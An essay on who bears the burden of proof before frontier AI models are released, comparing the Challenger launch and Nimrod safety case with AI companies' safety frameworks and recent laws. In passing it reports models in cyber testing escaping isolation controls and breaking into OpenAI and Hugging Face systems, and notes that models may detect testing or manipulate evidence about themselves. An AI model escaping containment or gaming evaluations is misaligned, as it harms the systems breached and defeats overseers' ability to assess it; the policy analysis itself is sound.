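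Now suppose the model's score rose from 25 to 45 percent during the extra training and was still rising when the developer stopped. Nobody has shown whether the model can help make a weapon. If the developer has the burden of proof, the reviewer rejects the claim that it can't. The developer can then train the model for longer and test it again, limit who may use it, or add safeguards and argue that they are enough. If the reviewer has the burden, the developer can release the model on the same evidence.

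Putting the burden of proof on the developer doesn't settle how safe the model has to be. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. Clymer and colleagues give one in a thousand as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use. If that period is a year, the second limit allows 10,000 times as much risk as the first, for a disaster of broadly similar size.

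As models improve, developers will also no longer be able to argue that their models lack dangerous abilities, as Buhl and colleagues expected. Joshua Clymer gave an example in reply to an email asking for his views for *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described their leading models as close to giving meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. A developer in that position has to show that its safeguards work. Clymer thought Anthropic could do this, because its safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of attempts by fairly skilled testers.

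### Would the rule amount to a ban?

Another reader of *Shifting the burden of proof* objected that its rule, taken literally, would ban AI development, because nobody can prove that an AI system is safe or seems to know what such a proof would look like. The reader thought looser versions might be no better. These might require companies to submit a six-thousand-page document that only large firms could afford to produce, or to prove something narrow that has little to do with safety, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

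Thiokol's engineers were held to an impossible standard of proof when they had to show that the launch was unsafe, and AI developers could face the same problem if they had to show that their systems are safe. When the standard is impossible to meet, the side with the burden of proof always loses, regardless of the evidence.

One reply is to ask for evidence that meets a stated standard, rather than proof. A regulator might say which abilities a developer must test for, how hard it must try to bring them out, and how much doubt may remain. Safety cases already work this way in principle, since Buhl and colleagues note that the claims in a safety case are rarely certain and that new evidence can overturn them. But experts haven't agreed on how good an AI safety case has to be. Buhl and colleagues still want companies to start writing safety cases, partly to develop the methods, but advise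 decision-makers not to rely on the cases until the methods are more robust.

Supporters of the rule can also accept that it would stop some systems. *Shifting the burden of proof* says that until companies have tests that can show a model is safe, everyone should err on the side of caution. Buhl and colleagues take a similar view of very capable future systems. If nobody can yet write an adequate safety case for a system with seriously dangerous abilities, they see that as a reason not to deploy the system, rather than a reason to give up on safety cases.

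How much the rule would stop depends on how quickly methods for showing safety improve. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies could make a high-assurance safety case for very advanced AI within about four years, or that they would slow down voluntarily if they couldn't. Clymer expects no high assurance against extinction-level risks for at least five years, although he thinks developers could become more than 90 percent confident that a superintelligent system was safe. Ninety percent confidence leaves a 10 percent chance that it isn't, which is not far below the 13 percent risk that statisticians later estimated for Challenger's launch. The rule would ban very advanced systems until the science improves, and its supporters should say so. It wouldn't ban weaker models, because developers can already write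 basic safety cases for them.

### When a safety case is hollow

A developer can also formally bear the burden of proof without having to meet it in practice. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft when one of them, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published his findings as the Nimrod Review in 2009.

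In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the RAF's side had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years to produce it. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. Forty percent of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, includes an extract from the review that gives an underlying reason, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave used Vaughan's term, the normalization of deviance, for the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody.

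Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could become "paper safety" too. They complain that most proposals start with a finished model and treat it as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, not simply because the test planes didn't crash. A safety case that reports only clean test results comes close to the attitude that *Shifting the burden of proof* set out to change. Such a case puts a real burden on the developer only if the developer also has to show that the tests would have found the danger.

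Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins summarizes her as arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence for that conclusion and ignore evidence against it. Greenblatt has the same worry about AI researchers. The remedy is for reviewers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

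Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject the charge that people write safety cases only at the end of development. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that Leveson gives too much weight to the Nimrod and doesn't show that safety cases fail in general. He agrees with her that there is little rigorous evidence either way, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one.

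Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues adapt his idea by proposing that outside experts write a risk case against an AI system, which a regulator would read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Their objection is fair as history, but it doesn't show that a second document arguing the other side would be useless.

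The burden of proof stays with the developer even when reviewers are asked to look for danger, as long as the decision goes against the developer if the search is inconclusive. A reviewer can search hard, find no clear danger, and still conclude that the developer hasn't shown the system to be safe.

Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which gives evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which shows that the evidence offered doesn't support the claim. Thiokol's engineers had a strong undercutting challenge, because no full-scale test had covered O-rings as cold as the forecast 29°F. But Lund thought he needed a rebuttal, proof that the motor would fail. In the weapons example, a reviewer only needs to point out that the developer stopped the extra training while the score was still rising, and doesn't have to show that the model can help a terrorist.

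## Who has to show what before an AI model is released today?

Before January 1986, NASA expected whoever wanted to fly to show that it was safe. AI companies can only have repeated NASA's reversal if they once had a similar rule, and for most of the field's history they didn't. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original safety framework to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, partly because tests fixed in advance might miss new risks. This was close to NASA's normal rule, except that Anthropic both made the case and judged it.

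Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

Both companies later loosened these rules. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its limit with a requirement for sufficient safeguards. The old limit already applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change may be smaller than it appears. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It still recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but says it can't commit to doing so alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

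This is the closest parallel in AI to NASA's reversal, but Anthropic changed its rule in public and gave reasons, while nobody at NASA decided to change the rule. The new policy also doesn't require people who favor delay to prove that a model is dangerous. It mostly leaves open what happens when nobody can tell whether it is.

### What the companies' rules require now

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. The other two cover models that could sabotage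 the organizations relying on them and models that automate research, especially AI research.

Plausible harm is enough to meet the sabotage threshold, but the weapons threshold requires that the model have the ability. The policy has no general rule for a model that might have it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, hear about it afterward. They have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but can't stop a release.

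Under the policy, Anthropic promises a delay only for models past the research threshold, and only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else or strong evidence that all its close competitors can argue convincingly that their own risks are contained. In a tight race with a careless competitor, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but hasn't promised to.

One part of the policy addresses a failure like the one in the Challenger case, where the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections. At least 200 Anthropic employees must now receive the full risk report, whereas until July all employees with regular clearance received it. Staff can also anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy.

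OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership's decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say publicly that it has done so.

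This puts the burden of proof on OpenAI but leaves the standard of proof largely unspecified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. OpenAI still applied the framework to a new model in September.

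Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels that could lead to severe harm without extra protections. Since 2025, the company's own staff have reviewed a safety case before the launch of a model that reaches one of these levels, and the company has extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

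### What the companies did when they weren't sure

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold but, unlike with every earlier model, it couldn't clearly rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, though the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

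In both cases, inconclusive evidence counted against the model. The burden of proof should have worked this way on the night before Challenger's launch, but for the AI companies the consequences of not meeting it were much milder. Each company could add safeguards and release the model instead of waiting, and each decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case about the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals once a model could automate enough AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for new models. So Anthropic resolved its doubt about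 the threshold in its own favor, but still did much of the work that crossing it would have required.

Anthropic made two more such judgments in November 2026, both about Claude Mythos 5.2. One was that the model hadn't crossed the higher biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who closely follows AI releases, agreed, but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt isn't evidence that Mythos is dangerous. It could still be enough to require more safeguards if Anthropic must rule the danger out, but not if someone else must show that the danger exists.

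The second judgment was about whether Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic said it hadn't, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. Here Anthropic acted on a forecast without waiting for proof, but under its policy, crossing the threshold leads mainly to more reporting and outside review, and doesn't by itself stop a release.

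OpenAI likewise said at first that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated at this level, and the rating again led to stronger safeguards for release.

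The best evidence against a reversal is the announcement on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had paused launches of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay. Nobody had to prove that the next model would be dangerous, but the company chose this delay, and its policy didn't clearly require it.

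Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to want more than this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

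The Axios account doesn't show whether anyone has asked these employees to prove that a model is dangerous, or what happens to an objection they can't prove, so it is unclear how closely their position resembles that of the Thiokol engineers. The models they were worried about were still unreleased. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

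### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most for these companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | Must the developer justify safety? | To whom? | Can anyone outside block a release? |
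|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, it must find the risks acceptable under criteria it has set beforehand | The EU's AI Office, in a report on the model | Nobody has to approve it first, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53 | No, but it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments | The public, with summaries about internal use going to a state emergency office | No, but the state can seek fines |
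| RAISE Act | No, its main duties are similar to California's | The public and a new state office | No, but the state can seek fines |

The EU code comes closest to NASA's normal rule. A developer that signs it agrees to go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. But the developer sets the criteria, and the AI Office doesn't have to agree before the release. To order extra safeguards because of the risk itself, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern. So the developer has the burden of proof when it decides whether to release, but a regulator who wants to overrule that decision has to make its own case.

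California's law requires a developer to disclose what it does about risk, but not to show that the remaining risk is low enough. A company that assessed a model, published an honest summary and followed a weak framework would comply. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, and the main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

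The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even the ban wouldn't have made developers prove safety in advance, because the state would have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable.

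These laws largely follow the companies' own frameworks, and OpenAI has published a separate document, described in OpenAI (2026), explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Both companies now want more than these laws require. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI has proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at each new threshold before going further, which clearly puts the burden of proof on them. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't settled where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

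### How an AI release differs from a shuttle launch

Thiokol built the motors and NASA decided whether to fly them, whereas an AI company builds the model, tests it and decides whether to release it. Since often only one party is involved, it is harder to say that the burden of proof has moved between parties. Even so, the decisive step in the Challenger case happened inside a single company, when four Thiokol managers polled themselves without their engineers. An AI company can make the same mistake, and it has no outside customer who might refuse to go ahead.

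Outside assessors could partly fill this role. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has begun similar work. This access gives assessors better evidence, since they can't point out a gap in a test without seeing how the company ran it, but it doesn't give them the authority to stop a release.

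Unlike a shuttle on the ground, which is mostly harmless, an AI model can also do harm before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in July 2026, when the company was testing models for cyberattack skills with some of their safeguards turned down. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applied only to releases would have come too late to prevent this. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

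Developers could be asked for evidence earlier, before they use a model internally or while they are still training it. Anthropic already reviews models before it uses them internally, and plans an experimental 14-day wait before using each new leading model to improve later ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing an advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It describes full safety cases as a long-term goal.

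Asking for proof of safety earlier creates a problem that NASA didn't have that night. A developer needs to run a model to find out what it can do, but running it may itself be dangerous. If the developer had to prove the model safe before any tests, it could never start. It could instead show that the test environment would contain the model, a narrower claim that it can check first with weaker models. The July incident shows that this claim needs strong evidence too. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. It also paused training and testing of its most capable models.

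Thiokol's engineers could compare the forecast temperature with the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. AI developers have no agreed scale for measuring how far a new model is from those already used safely. Anthropic has revised its definition of the research threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to apply. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But a better perplexity score might not show which dangerous abilities the model had gained.

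NASA's temperature limits were less settled than that suggests, though. The engineers' best argument was that the launch would be outside all earlier experience, and they could make it without an exact limit. Developers can often say that their strongest new model is outside all earlier experience too.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument as numbered claims, much like a safety case. One claim is that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and Anthropic supports it partly with its experience with earlier models. NASA's managers similarly relied on earlier flights. Anthropic also cites tests of the new models, and lists as a limitation of its argument that abilities and behavior might change suddenly as models grow. A reviewer who took that limitation seriously would give earlier models little weight when judging a much stronger one.

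Unlike an O-ring, a model can also notice that someone is testing it and behave differently. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence for models that automate research, because these models might have manipulated much of the evidence about themselves.

The last difference is how much is lost by waiting. NASA could have waited a few days with little loss. In his essay, Amodei told Axios readers that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he also considers the benefits people lose if nobody builds the technology, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who wants to delay a useful model has to take such losses seriously.

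But if people would lose a lot from a delay, that is mainly a reason to accept a somewhat higher risk, or weaker evidence that the risk is low. It doesn't mean the people asking for a delay should have to prove the model is dangerous. A regulator could allow a cancer-research model to carry more risk than a video generator and still require both developers to show that their model's risk is acceptable.

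Some of the cost also comes from competition, and would shrink if every leading company had to meet the same requirement. Amodei argues for common rules partly for this reason, although he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. But one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost, especially if competitors kept releasing models.
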